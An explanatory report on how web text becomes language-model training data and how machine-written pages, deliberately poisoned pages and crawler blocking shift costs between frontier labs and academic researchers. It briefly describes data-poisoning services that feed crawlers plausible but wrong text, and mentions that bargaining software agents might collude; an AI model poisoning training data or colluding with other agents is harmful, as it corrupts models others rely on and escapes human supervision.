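# Contaminated and restricted web data: effects on frontier labs and academic researchers

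## How a training corpus is made from the public web

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text that runs to trillions of words for current models. Most of that text comes from public web pages. Developers measure it in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model splits text into.

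Until recently, anyone could collect and study the text and media of the open web without payment or permission, and both companies and universities did. Now language models generate much of what appears on the web, some site owners publish pages meant to damage AI training, and many sites block crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) or charge for access.

People disagree about whether these changes will leave model development to a few rich companies, the frontier labs. These labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models of their time. "Academic researchers" here means researchers at universities, public institutes and non-profits who work without a frontier lab's budget. The three changes affect different steps in turning web pages into training text, so this section describes those steps first.

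### Who collects the pages

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl because crawling the whole web takes money and expertise, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). Common Crawl is a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives its archive away free. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes and dated its importance for AI to 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, which was trained partly on Common Crawl's pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) argues that developers use the archive so often, and for so much of their training data, that it has become a foundation of the field.

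Common Crawl usually releases a new crawl every month or two. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), two weeks of crawling that month yielded 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed. About a third of the pages had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

Frontier labs also crawl the web themselves. OpenAI's training crawler is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. A lab with its own crawler chooses which sites to visit and how often, and it can collect pages that Common Crawl missed. Anthropic (2026) reports that the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 was collected from March 2024 to July 2026. Anthropic's *Model training notice* also lists datasets that the company buys from third parties.

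A well-funded non-profit can also do some of its own crawling. The Allen Institute for AI used its crawler, AI2Bot, to gather academic papers for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the crawl collected 238 million PDF documents. The crawl targeted academic sites and paper repositories, but the team used Common Crawl for general web text.

### One page through the pipeline

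FineWeb is a good example of what happens next because its makers published the code and tested each step. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Suppose one page in those snapshots is a beekeeper's account, in English, of how to keep hives alive through the winter.

**Crawl.** Before fetching a page, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, checks the site's robots.txt, a file that specifies which crawlers may collect the site's pages. If the file allows it, CCBot fetches the page and stores the raw HTML, including any menus, cookie notices and advertisements.

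**Text extraction.** A program then extracts the main text from each page and discards the rest. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of every page, but the FineWeb team found that it kept too much clutter. For one 2019 crawl, the ready-made version contained about 254 billion tokens and the team's own extraction about 200 billion, yet the model trained on the smaller set performed better. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report counts extraction among the costliest steps and suggests that teams with less money might settle for the ready-made text. Teams with bigger budgets could therefore get cleaner data even before the recent changes.

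A blocklist removes adult sites, and a small classifier estimates the language of each page. FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65.

**Rule-based filters** apply crude tests of form, removing pages that are repetitive, too short, or mostly symbols. They keep the beekeeper's page but remove a page of search keywords. After this step, the 96 snapshots held roughly 36 trillion tokens.

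FineWeb's makers do not report how many pages they had removed by this point, but an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, gives a rough idea because FineWeb reuses some of its filters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports that 48% of documents remained after language identification and 23% after the rule-based filters.

**Removal of duplicates.** The web is full of mirrors, templates and copied articles, and successive crawls fetch many of the same pages again. FineWeb looks for near-copies with a method called MinHash. It takes every run of five consecutive words in a document, turns the runs into numbers with 112 different functions, and keeps the smallest number that each function produces. For any one function, two documents share that smallest number with probability *s*, where *s* is the similarity of their sets of five-word runs. The 112 numbers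 fall into 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of a match is therefore

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14},$$

which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85. From each cluster of duplicates one document survives, picked at random.

The team began by removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, this hardly improved the models. In the oldest crawls the procedure had deleted up to 90% of the text, and in the 2013 crawl that they examined, the deleted part was better than what remained: the survivors were heavy with advertisements and keyword lists that nobody had bothered to copy. The team then removed duplicates only within each snapshot and kept 20 trillion tokens. One consequence is easy to miss. If the beekeeper's page stayed online for five years, FineWeb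 may contain it many times over. When the team tried keeping a single document per web address, only 5.6 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens were left, so the stock of distinct text is a good deal smaller than the headline figure. (That version also trained worse models.)

FineWeb took some of its filters from C4, an older corpus, and added three new ones. The new filters drop a page if too few of its lines end in punctuation, too many of its characters are in repeated lines, or too many of its lines are very short. After filtering, the first release of FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens.

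**Quality classifier.** The earlier steps don't assess whether a page is worth reading. For a stricter edition, FineWeb-Edu, the team had Meta's Llama 3 model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades, and ran that model over the whole corpus. Removing pages that scored below 3 cut 92% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens. A small test model trained on the remainder scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb without this filter. The filter probably keeps the beekeeper's page, but it tends to remove travel, entertainment and business pages.

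The table sets FineWeb beside RefinedWeb and the newer web corpus behind Olmo 3. The units differ, because each team reported its own.

| What is left after | RefinedWeb (documents) | FineWeb (tokens) | Olmo 3 web data (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 100% | not reported | 252.6 billion |
| Language identification | 48% | not reported | not reported |
| Rule-based filters | 23% | 36 trillion | 38.8 billion |
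| Removal of duplicates | about 10% | 20 trillion | 9.7 billion |
| Further rules | none applied | 15 trillion | none applied |
| Quality classifier | none applied | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) | sorted by score, then sampled |

Fewer than 4% of Olmo 3's crawled documents reached its quality classifier. Most of what crawlers collected was already unusable long before chatbots existed.

Web text is seldom the whole corpus. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different blends of sources to predict which blend would work best. Their final mixture had about 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly three quarters from the general web pool, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. They also repeated the best web pages. One example from their recipe drops the bottom 40% of pages by quality score and includes the top 5% seven times.

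### Pretraining, post-training and degrees of openness

This corpus is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences and tasks to shape how the model behaves. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its pretraining and follow-up stages took about 47 days, and its post-training took about nine. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole run cost $2.75 million, at $2 per hour for each Nvidia H100 chip.

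Changes to the web mainly affect pretraining. Post-training relies much more on material that developers commission or generate, including synthetic data, which is training text that they deliberately produce with a model. Developers also use synthetic data before post-training, though. It made up more than half of the 100 billion tokens in the middle stage of Olmo 3's training, between the main pretraining run and post-training.

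Developers also differ in how much of this they publish. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes the training data only in outline, as a proprietary mix of public web information, other public and private datasets, and sources such as synthetic data. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3, but its training data and methods remain mostly unpublished. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat their data curation methods as trade secrets, even when they release the parameters.

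A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe, so that others can retrace how it was made. Researchers can search Olmo 3's corpus for the documents behind a given answer, but nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen 3. Publishing the data also exposes a developer to scrutiny of where it came from, so fully open projects are less free than closed ones to use legally doubtful text.

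### Where the three changes enter

The first two changes are both forms of contamination: machine-written or deliberately harmful material mixed into web data. (Elsewhere in machine learning the word often refers to test questions that leak into training data. Here it does not.)

Crawls collect machine-written text, and filtering tends to leave it in. The older filters were built to catch spam such as keyword lists and boilerplate, which can be recognized by its form. A chatbot's article on wintering bees has full sentences, punctuation and paragraphs, and it repeats no other page word for word, so none of the rules described above is aimed at it. A developer can leave such text in at no extra cost for now and accept whatever harm it does to the model. Removing it means buying better filters and more raw text. If a fraction *m* of otherwise usable pages is machine-written and a perfect detector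 removes them all, the developer needs 1/(1 − *m*) times as many pages for the same yield, which is a third more at *m* = 0.25. Real detectors also discard some human writing, which increases the number of pages needed.

The two main types of deliberately harmful pages are crawler traps, which answer a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages, and data-poisoning services, which serve text and code that reads normally but is wrong (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Anti-AI in the Wild*). A trap wastes the crawler operator's time and bandwidth, while poisoned text does its damage after the crawling stage. When Zhang and colleagues ran the output of such tools through public curation pipelines, the pipelines kept or rejected documents by their format and did not check whether the content was correct, which would have required knowledge of the subject.

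Better filters are expensive to develop but much cheaper to copy. Choosing FineWeb's filtering rules meant training over 70 small models, which took an estimated 80,000 H100 hours, or $160,000 at the price Ettinger and colleagues use. Running its educational classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 hours, or $12,000. Anyone may now reuse the result for free, whereas a filter that a frontier lab keeps private helps only that lab.

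The third change takes effect before the pipeline begins. An access restriction is any technical, contractual or legal barrier to collecting a website's content, from a robots.txt file to a paywall. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consent in Crisis* that robots.txt has no legal force of its own and works only if crawlers obey it, although all major search engines do. A site can set different rules for different crawlers, such as allowing Google's search crawler but blocking CCBot. Terms of service can also forbid a use, such as AI training, regardless of who collects the content. Most automatic crawlers ignore those terms, but a site owner may be able to sue over them.

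Filtering cannot recover a page that the crawler never fetched. Obtaining that page requires permission, which often means payment. Blocking Common Crawl also affects the datasets built from it. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so its own dataset and everything else derived from Common Crawl does too. One line in a site's robots.txt can therefore keep its new pages out of every future corpus that academic researchers build from the archive, while a lab's own crawler may still be allowed on the site, or the lab may regain access through a contract.

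### Why recent text suffers first

Later changes to the web do not alter existing crawls, and the older ones are still free to download. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that machine-written text appeared on close to none of the crawlable web's pages before 2022 and on about 24% by August 2026. *DataComp-LM* offers a pool of text from every Common Crawl file of 2013 to 2022, which takes up 340 terabytes even when compressed. Because ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, a team that trains on this pool today will find very little chatbot text in it.

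The archive may not stay complete. Common Crawl honours deletion requests, and Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that a trade body has demanded that Common Crawl remove members' pages from past crawls too. For now, though, a researcher who wants to compare two filters, or to study how a model learns grammar or arithmetic, loses little by using text from 2019.

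A model can't learn about an election, a new drug or a new version of a programming library from text that predates it. Fully open projects are already behind on recent data. Olmo 3, released at the end of 2025, used web pages up to December 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, whereas Anthropic's crawler was collecting until the month before the company published its summary for Claude Opus 5. FineWeb has grown since its release, to more than 18.5 trillion tokens according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Its makers had planned to add new crawls as they came out, so most of that growth presumably dates from the years when machine-written pages multiplied and sites began to block crawlers.

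## Three views on who gains when web data gets worse

Fully open projects already lag on recent text, and they may fall further behind as machine-written text spreads across the web and more sites restrict access. Some people expect the largest labs to gain an advantage because only they can afford to buy the kind of data that used to be free on the web. Others argue that the effect is small, because one group can clean the data and share it with everyone, and because who can build a model depends on other inputs. Publishers see restrictions as the solution. They argue that developers who copy without paying are reducing the supply of good writing, and that blocks and contracts are how writers get paid.

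### Only the largest labs can pay

The Data Provenance Initiative, the volunteer research group behind *Consent in Crisis*, makes the most direct argument that data restrictions will concentrate AI development in a few companies. Its members told Mozilla that if crawling restrictions keep spreading and crawlers respect them, only incumbents will produce the best models, because nobody else will have the money for licences and curation. Newcomers would have to choose between respecting site owners' wishes and competing on equal terms.

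Whether crawlers respect the restrictions matters a good deal, because if only some obey robots.txt, the developers who comply are at a disadvantage. Fully open projects are likely to comply, since anyone can inspect their corpora.

*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) gives a fuller account of why sites are closing. Macpherson works for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, and Tumadóttir for Creative Commons, the non-profit whose licences let authors share their work freely. They describe two forces that reinforce each other. In "extractive enclosure", dominant technology firms treat human knowledge as free raw material and then lock up the best of it. The firms sign exclusive licences, sue other companies that scrape, lobby against laws that would make them disclose their training data, and sometimes override a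 site's signals or disguise their crawlers. In "defensive enclosure", publishers and other rights holders respond by restricting access to protect themselves from what they regard as exploitation.

From there the argument runs in four steps.

1. The best text goes first. The Data Provenance Initiative found that news, articles, review sites and social media were closing fastest. What stays open is more often organizations' own pages, weaker blogs and online shops.
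2. Getting the closed text back takes contracts, lawyers and staff.
3. Those costs do not shrink much when the developer is small.
4. Large firms also have other places to turn, including private data of their own.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir conclude that the emerging exchange may suit large AI developers and rights holders while "shutting out everybody else". They add that falling data quality makes the loss of access worse. Filters have to be paid for as well as licences.

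Some scientific publishers, like newspapers, are restricting how their work can be used. *From Signals to Infrastructure*, by Tumadóttir and Pearson, mentions open-access publishers that now recommend a Creative Commons licence forbidding commercial use and altered copies. Anyone can still read the articles, but a team that wants to train a model on them and release it has to work out how the licence conditions apply to the model.

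Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, profits when the startups it funds do well, and free data lowers their costs. Writing for the firm in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) says that startups are badly placed to negotiate custom licences with powerful publishers or work through complicated terms of service, and that they lack the large private datasets that can make public web data unnecessary. Perault also counts researchers, civil society groups and archives such as Common Crawl as collateral damage from restrictions on web data.

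The other organization is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose stated mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, an ITIF paper, warns that legal duties burden small developers and that strict countries will lose AI work to permissive ones. The evidence for the second concern is thin. ITIF cites a count of 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from the European Union, and says only that the gap may reflect access to data "among other factors". Those places also differ in capital and chips.

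Members of this camp propose different policies. Perault would let publishers enforce paywalls but would stop them from using terms of service to forbid what copyright law allows. ITIF would give legal protection to developers that respect opt-out signals such as robots.txt, filter out sensitive personal data and describe their training data in general terms. ITIF's plan would remove a legal risk, but it wouldn't ease the shortage that the Data Provenance Initiative describes, because sites that block crawlers would stay closed.

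In *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, Werdmuller (2026) says that Macpherson and Tumadóttir treat training as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They also want to protect scraping in the public interest, including by researchers and journalists. Werdmuller, who is sympathetic, considers it completely rational for a newsroom fighting for its survival to close off its content. But he warns that the tools publishers buy to defend themselves could become centralized and monopolistic too.

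Macpherson and Tumadóttir say that the open web rested on a bargain in which publishers supplied content and platforms returned credit and traffic. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, replies that no such bargain existed. He says that most people online are just talking to each other, and that closing off your work is a natural response to scraping only if your business model already included restricting access. He expects a newly negotiated bargain to favour institutions and burden ordinary people with legalese. Downes may be right that there was no bargain, but the cost argument doesn't depend on one, because a newcomer who needs a licence has to pay for it either way.

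### What a fixed cost does to a small budget

A simple model shows how much work the fixed costs do:

$$\text{data cost} = F + \frac{c\,T}{y}$$

Here *F* is the fixed cost of access and filters, such as licence fees, lawyers and the engineers who build a detector. *T* is the number of tokens the developer wants to train on, and *y* is the share of raw text that survives filtering, so the developer has to process *T*/*y* raw tokens to get *T*. Fetching, storing and filtering each raw token costs *c*.

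These figures are invented. Let *F* be $10 million and *c* be $5 per billion raw tokens. A frontier lab with a budget of $1 billion wants 20 trillion tokens, and an academic group with $2 million wants 5 trillion. At first 10% of raw text survives filtering, but the share falls to 5% when contamination gets worse.

| Invented example | Data cost at *y* = 10% | Data cost at *y* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
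| Frontier lab, $1 billion budget | $11 million (1.1% of budget) | $12 million (1.2%) |
| Academic group alone, $2 million budget | $10.25 million (513%) | $10.5 million (525%) |
| Each of 50 academic groups sharing one corpus | $205,000 (10.3%) | $210,000 (10.5%) |

Nearly all the harm comes from the fixed cost, *F*, which is 1% of the lab's budget but five times the academic group's. If 50 groups share it, each pays $200,000. Halving the yield hardly matters by comparison, because raw text is cheap in this example. Contamination would hurt small developers mainly by raising *F*, if it forced them to build better filters.

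The third row holds only if the groups can share everything *F* pays for. Filters are easy to share, but licences usually aren't. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that the large licensing deals typically sell access for a limited time, while the seller keeps ownership. A university that buys such access can't normally hand the text to 49 others. If $8 million of the $10 million goes on licences and the rest on filters, sharing the filters lowers each group's fixed cost only to $8.04 million, about four times its whole budget.

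So what *F* consists of matters more than its size. In real markets, though, *F* can differ between buyers, because sellers can charge a university less than they charge OpenAI. Some text may also not be for sale to a small buyer at any price, which no value of *F* can represent.

### One clean corpus can serve everyone

The case for a small effect is based on data being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others. A thousand teams can train on FineWeb or reuse its filters at the same time, whereas a GPU that is training one model can't train another at the same moment.

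Most of the premises come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, both at Open Data Labs. They say free public datasets hold down the price of private data, because a seller can't charge much for something a buyer can nearly replace with Common Crawl. They note that governments and volunteers also support free datasets in other fields, such as the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, and the European Space Agency's Copernicus satellite images. They also find that most data licences are non-exclusive, so a publisher that sells one lab access to an archive can usually still sell it to others.

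A further premise is that inputs other than web data already keep academic researchers away from the frontier. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute (chips and the data centres that house them) and highly paid staff. Companies can also commission new material from experts or train on what their own users type, neither of which depends on the state of the public web. If the premise holds, a dirtier or more closed web changes little about who can build a frontier model. Frontier development could still be highly concentrated, but web data would not be the cause.

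A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, estimates that less than half of 1% of private American investment in AI goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data. If frontier labs spend so little on licences, licences can hardly explain most of their lead. But the estimate doesn't show what the labs would spend if they had to pay for all the text they use, because Sulzberger's complaint is that they take most of it without paying.

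Oderinwale and Kazlauskas do not themselves conclude that the web's decline matters little for who can build models, and parts of their paper suggest that it does matter. They note that data is nonrival only in principle, since contamination and overuse can make a dataset less useful to the next person. Restrictions on crawling have also made data excludable in practice, meaning that owners can keep others out. A subscription database likewise could serve the whole world at almost no extra cost but serves only those who pay.

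They also describe two obstacles that slow every purchase. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but examining it allows copying, so sellers hesitate to show it. Inspection also doesn't reveal whether the seller had the right to sell. Intermediaries vouch for the data for a fee. This raises *F*, which a company with a legal department can bear more easily.

Nonrivalry can even favour the largest labs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti showing that nonrivalry produces increasing returns to scale. A lab that keeps an excellent corpus private can reuse it in every model it trains, at almost no extra cost. Everyone else would gain if the lab published the corpus, but the lab has reason not to. Such data will be available to everyone only if someone is willing to pay for it and give it away.

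How far compute can replace data is also unsettled. A developer with plenty of chips can generate synthetic text, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas doubt that this can fully replace varied real-world data for rare cases and new subjects. They say nobody has yet measured the rate at which compute replaces data. The conclusion that web data hardly affects who can build a model holds only if that rate is high or if old and shared text is good enough.

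### Restrictions as the remedy

Publishers base their argument on the cost of producing original work. In the speech *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, Sulzberger told news executives that the Times spent over $2 billion in 2025 to publish nearly half a million articles, photos, videos and podcasts. He says AI companies accept that they must pay for engineers, chips and electricity, but take the writing without consent or compensation. Sulzberger has a direct stake, since the Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its work.

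Search engines also copied the news, but they sent readers back to publishers, who could earn money from them through advertising and subscriptions. A chatbot that answers the question itself removes the reason to click, so newspapers lose revenue and employ fewer reporters. Sulzberger argues that AI products can't fill the gap because they draw on the public record and struggle to add to it. ITIF weakens this claim somewhat by describing agents that contact businesses to gather information, but calling a restaurant is very different from reporting on a war. With fewer reporters, both readers and future models have less new information to learn from.

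Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) relates this to bargaining power. AI systems need a continuing supply of good human writing, so a company that destroys the economic conditions for producing it damages its own product. The article's argument for charging Google and Microsoft is more notable because both companies donate to Brookings, a research institute. The article also cites a European Parliament study, which found that creators tend to produce less after discovering that developers trained on their work without paying. According to the Social Science Research Council, the fuller Open Markets Institute report behind the article predicts a gradual "sloppification" of AI output as human writing dries up.

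*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes this worry as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone draws on a shared resource and nobody has a reason to replenish it. Copying an article leaves it intact, so the resource that could run down is the supply of new articles. If the publishers are right, the damage will show up first in text about recent events.

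A free copy is therefore harmful even when the person who makes it has no commercial aim, which is why publishers have targeted Common Crawl. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the trade association News/Media Alliance accuses the archive of straying from its original purpose to enrich large AI companies, and of making it harder for publishers to sell them licences. The association asks Common Crawl to delete publishers' pages on request, warn users against unauthorized use and list contact details for buying a licence.

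The association goes further in demanding that Common Crawl's terms prohibit use of the repository "for AI purposes". Elsewhere in the same statement, its president, Danielle Coffey, mentions only commercial use. Read literally, the demand would stop a university from training a small model on the archive as well as stopping a frontier lab, and the university is far less likely to have its own crawler as an alternative.

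Digital Content Next, which represents many major American publishers, made a similar demand in June 2026. Tobitt reports that the group's lawyer told Common Crawl by letter to stop "scraping, retaining, or sharing" members' protected content and questioned whether the archive obeyed the opt-outs it had already received. The group's chief executive, Jason Kint, wrote *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* in September, just after both sides in the New York Times case had asked the court to rule without a trial and after the Justice Department had backed OpenAI. Kint (2026) objects that the defendants use national security and competition with China to justify a radical revision of fair use.

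Publishers are also organizing. The Daily Mail's owner has joined the Financial Times, the BBC, the Associated Press and others on the board of a coalition on publishers' usage rights (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*). In September 2026, about 300 publishers lobbied Congress for a bill that would fine AI crawlers up to $53,000 per violation for hiding their identity (Stan, 2026, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*). Such a law would punish concealment, so it should pose little risk to research crawlers that identify themselves. Of the publishers' demands, this is probably the easiest for academic researchers to accept.

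A legal objection could undermine the licensing remedy. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War Between News Publishers and AI Firms?* points out that a court has already found no legal entitlement to a licensing market. If training is fair use, labs don't have to pay just because others do. Publishers would then have to block crawlers or sell things that fair use doesn't cover, such as access behind a paywall.

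Some people who want publishers to be paid also object to how the gains are distributed. The Brookings article says that local newspapers, non-English outlets and individual journalists are effectively absent from the licensing market. Google and Microsoft sell the AI products that draw readers away and are also helping to build the systems through which publishers must sell. Enforcing one's rights also has a fixed cost. Sulzberger says that the Times has spent over $20 million on its lawsuit in two and a half years, and that most news organizations can't afford to go to court. The Brookings article's view of the current market is therefore close to that of Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who fear a deal between large buyers and large sellers.

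The form of payment could change this. The Brookings article favours statutory licensing, in which the law sets the rate so that nobody has to negotiate, though publishers can opt out and make their own deals. In the cost model, this moves the price of access from *F* to *c*. If the invented academic group used free filters and paid a statutory rate of $10 per billion raw tokens instead of negotiating licences, its *c* would rise from $5 to $15 and its data would cost $750,000, or 38% of its budget. That is a heavy cost, but far less than the $10.25 million in the table. The frontier lab would pay four times as much because it needs four times as much text.

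Jurcys and Fenwick suggest reducing the cost of negotiation another way, by having software agents bargain over access and payment on behalf of authors and users. They warn that the agents might collude or fail to coordinate, and they want human institutions to supervise them. Either scheme could get writers paid without reserving their work for the richest buyers, but a fully open project would gain little unless the licence also allowed it to publish the text.

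### Where the views part

Some of this dispute is about fairness, such as whether a newspaper deserves payment, and no measurement will settle that. The predictions about who gains rest on different answers to five factual questions.

1. **Does contamination harm training?** If models learn about as well from a web full of machine-written pages, developers can skip the expensive detectors and a small lab loses little. The case for concentration would then rest on access alone. The publishers' forecast of "sloppification" would also be in trouble, at least for the near future.

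2. **Do filters cope?** A good public filter costs its users almost nothing, which favours the argument from sharing. That advantage fades if machine-written and poisoned pages change so quickly that somebody has to rebuild the filter every few months. *F* then becomes a recurring bill, and free copies of last year's filter are worth less and less.

3. **Whom do blocks bind?** The Data Provenance Initiative's warning assumes that crawlers comply, and the publishers' remedy works only if the largest labs comply or pay. There is an unhappy middle case in which blocks stop Common Crawl and the universities while a few companies carry on crawling. Academic researchers would lose access, and the publishers would still not get paid.

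4. **What does payment buy?** It might fund new reporting, or mostly add to the income of a few large publishers. For the buyer, what matters is whether licensed text makes a model noticeably better than one trained on free text. If it doesn't, a lab that can afford licences has bought legal safety and not much of a lead.

5. **Do substitutes suffice?** Academic researchers can fall back on old crawls, shared corpora, openly licensed text and synthetic data. The better these work, the stronger the case that a worse web has little effect on who can build models. Good substitutes would also weaken the publishers, because a developer that can do without their archives has less reason to pay for them. Recent news is the hardest thing to replace.

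## Machine-written text on the web and its effect on training

The damage machine-written text could do depends partly on how much of it crawlers collect. The most thorough count, by Visokay and colleagues, put the share at about 24% of pages in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages, across all languages, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dating back to January 2019. The count covers only pages that yield at least 500 characters of main text (roughly 80 English words), which make up 58% of captured pages. The 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a language model then edited, so the share that language models wrote from scratch is smaller.

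### How the 24% estimate works

Detectors of machine-written text flag some human writing by mistake and miss some machine writing. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and measured how often each made both kinds of error.

Open Pangram is a free detector that the company Pangram made by training a language model with 3 billion parameters on labelled examples. It scored every page, while Binoculars scored only pages that contained English. Binoculars needs no labelled examples because it measures how predictable a text is to a pair of related language models, and chatbots tend to write predictable text.

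Chatbots wrote almost nothing on the web before 2022, so any page flagged in the 30 older crawls is probably a false positive. In those crawls, the detector Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, apparently because site templates triggered it. To check this, the team ran a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged two.

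To measure how often the detector missed machine-written text, the team used benchmark collections of texts whose authorship was known. Open Pangram detected about 73% of the fully machine-written texts in English but only 36% of those in other languages.

The simplest way to correct for both errors is

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-f}{s-f},$$

where *f* is the share of human pages that the detector flags and *s* is the share of machine-written pages that it catches. If Open Pangram flagged 20% of a set of English pages, the corrected share would be (0.20 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or 22.8%. The team's Bayesian model does a more elaborate version of this. It sorts pages by language, length, type of domain and how well connected the site is, estimates the error rates and the true shares together, and allows the detectors' accuracy to shift once after 2021. It then weights the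 groups to match the whole crawl. The result for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, then by 8.1 points a year. It also varies a lot between parts of the web.

| Pages in August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|
| Best-connected domains | 11.6% |
| Least connected domains | 27.5% |
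| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Visokay and colleagues measured how connected a domain is with PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains that link to it, and divided domains into six tiers. The top tier has about 900 domains, including the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times. The bottom two hold 99% of all domains, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder, and account for nearly four fifths of the growth since 2021. Long pages are twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text. Since developers train on tokens rather than pages, the AI share of the web text that a model sees before any filtering is probably above 24%.

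The credible interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Fifteen versions of the model, all of which assumed a single shift in detector accuracy, gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. When the team let the false-alarm rate drift from crawl to crawl in a smaller pilot, the latest estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. Nobody has labels for recent web pages, so a rise in flags could mean more machine-written text or a detector that has become worse at recognizing human writing.

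Binoculars was nearly useless on web pages, so it did little to settle this. It flagged only 8–13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, and its fitted accuracy was close to chance. The estimate therefore depends mainly on one company's detector.

### Why Pew and Graphite report different shares

Two other counts from 2026 also drew on Common Crawl but reached very different figures. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center in the United States, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages. Graphite, a marketing agency that advises companies on how to rank in search results, estimated in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI wrote about 50% of new English articles.

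| Count | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% |

Most of the gap between 10% and 50% comes from the age of the pages. A crawl made in 2026 includes many older pages, such as those from 2015, that no chatbot wrote. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only pages published since ChatGPT's release, their figure rose to 35%. Pew Research Center notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and that these are not a random subset. Graphite's sample is narrower still, because it includes only pages with a date, at least 100 words and the hidden label that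 marks a page as an article for search engines. Sites that add this label probably care about search traffic, and such sites have the most reason to publish cheap text in bulk.

The difference between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues report for English is harder to explain, because both teams ran Open Pangram on the same archive. Pew included very short pages and gave the detector all the text on each page, including menus. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without their text extraction and length limit, the same detector would flag 13–19% of English pages. They say Pew's figure falls within this range, but 10% is below it.

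Pew also seems to have set a stricter threshold, since its false-alarm rate on old pages was about 1%, compared with 4.5%. A stricter threshold misses more machine writing, and Pew did not correct for misses. With *f* = 1% and *s* = 72.5%, the formula above raises 10% to 12.6%, and a lower catch rate would raise it further. The higher figure is more relevant to training, because developers also extract the main text and discard short pages.

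The counts also differ on the trend. In Graphite's count, the machine-written share reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. If half of all new text were machine-written and that share held steady, the share in the whole crawl would rise towards half more and more slowly, but Visokay and colleagues found that its growth sped up. Both findings can be right if the recent growth comes from pages that aren't articles, such as small-business sites, or from owners who rewrite old pages with a chatbot.

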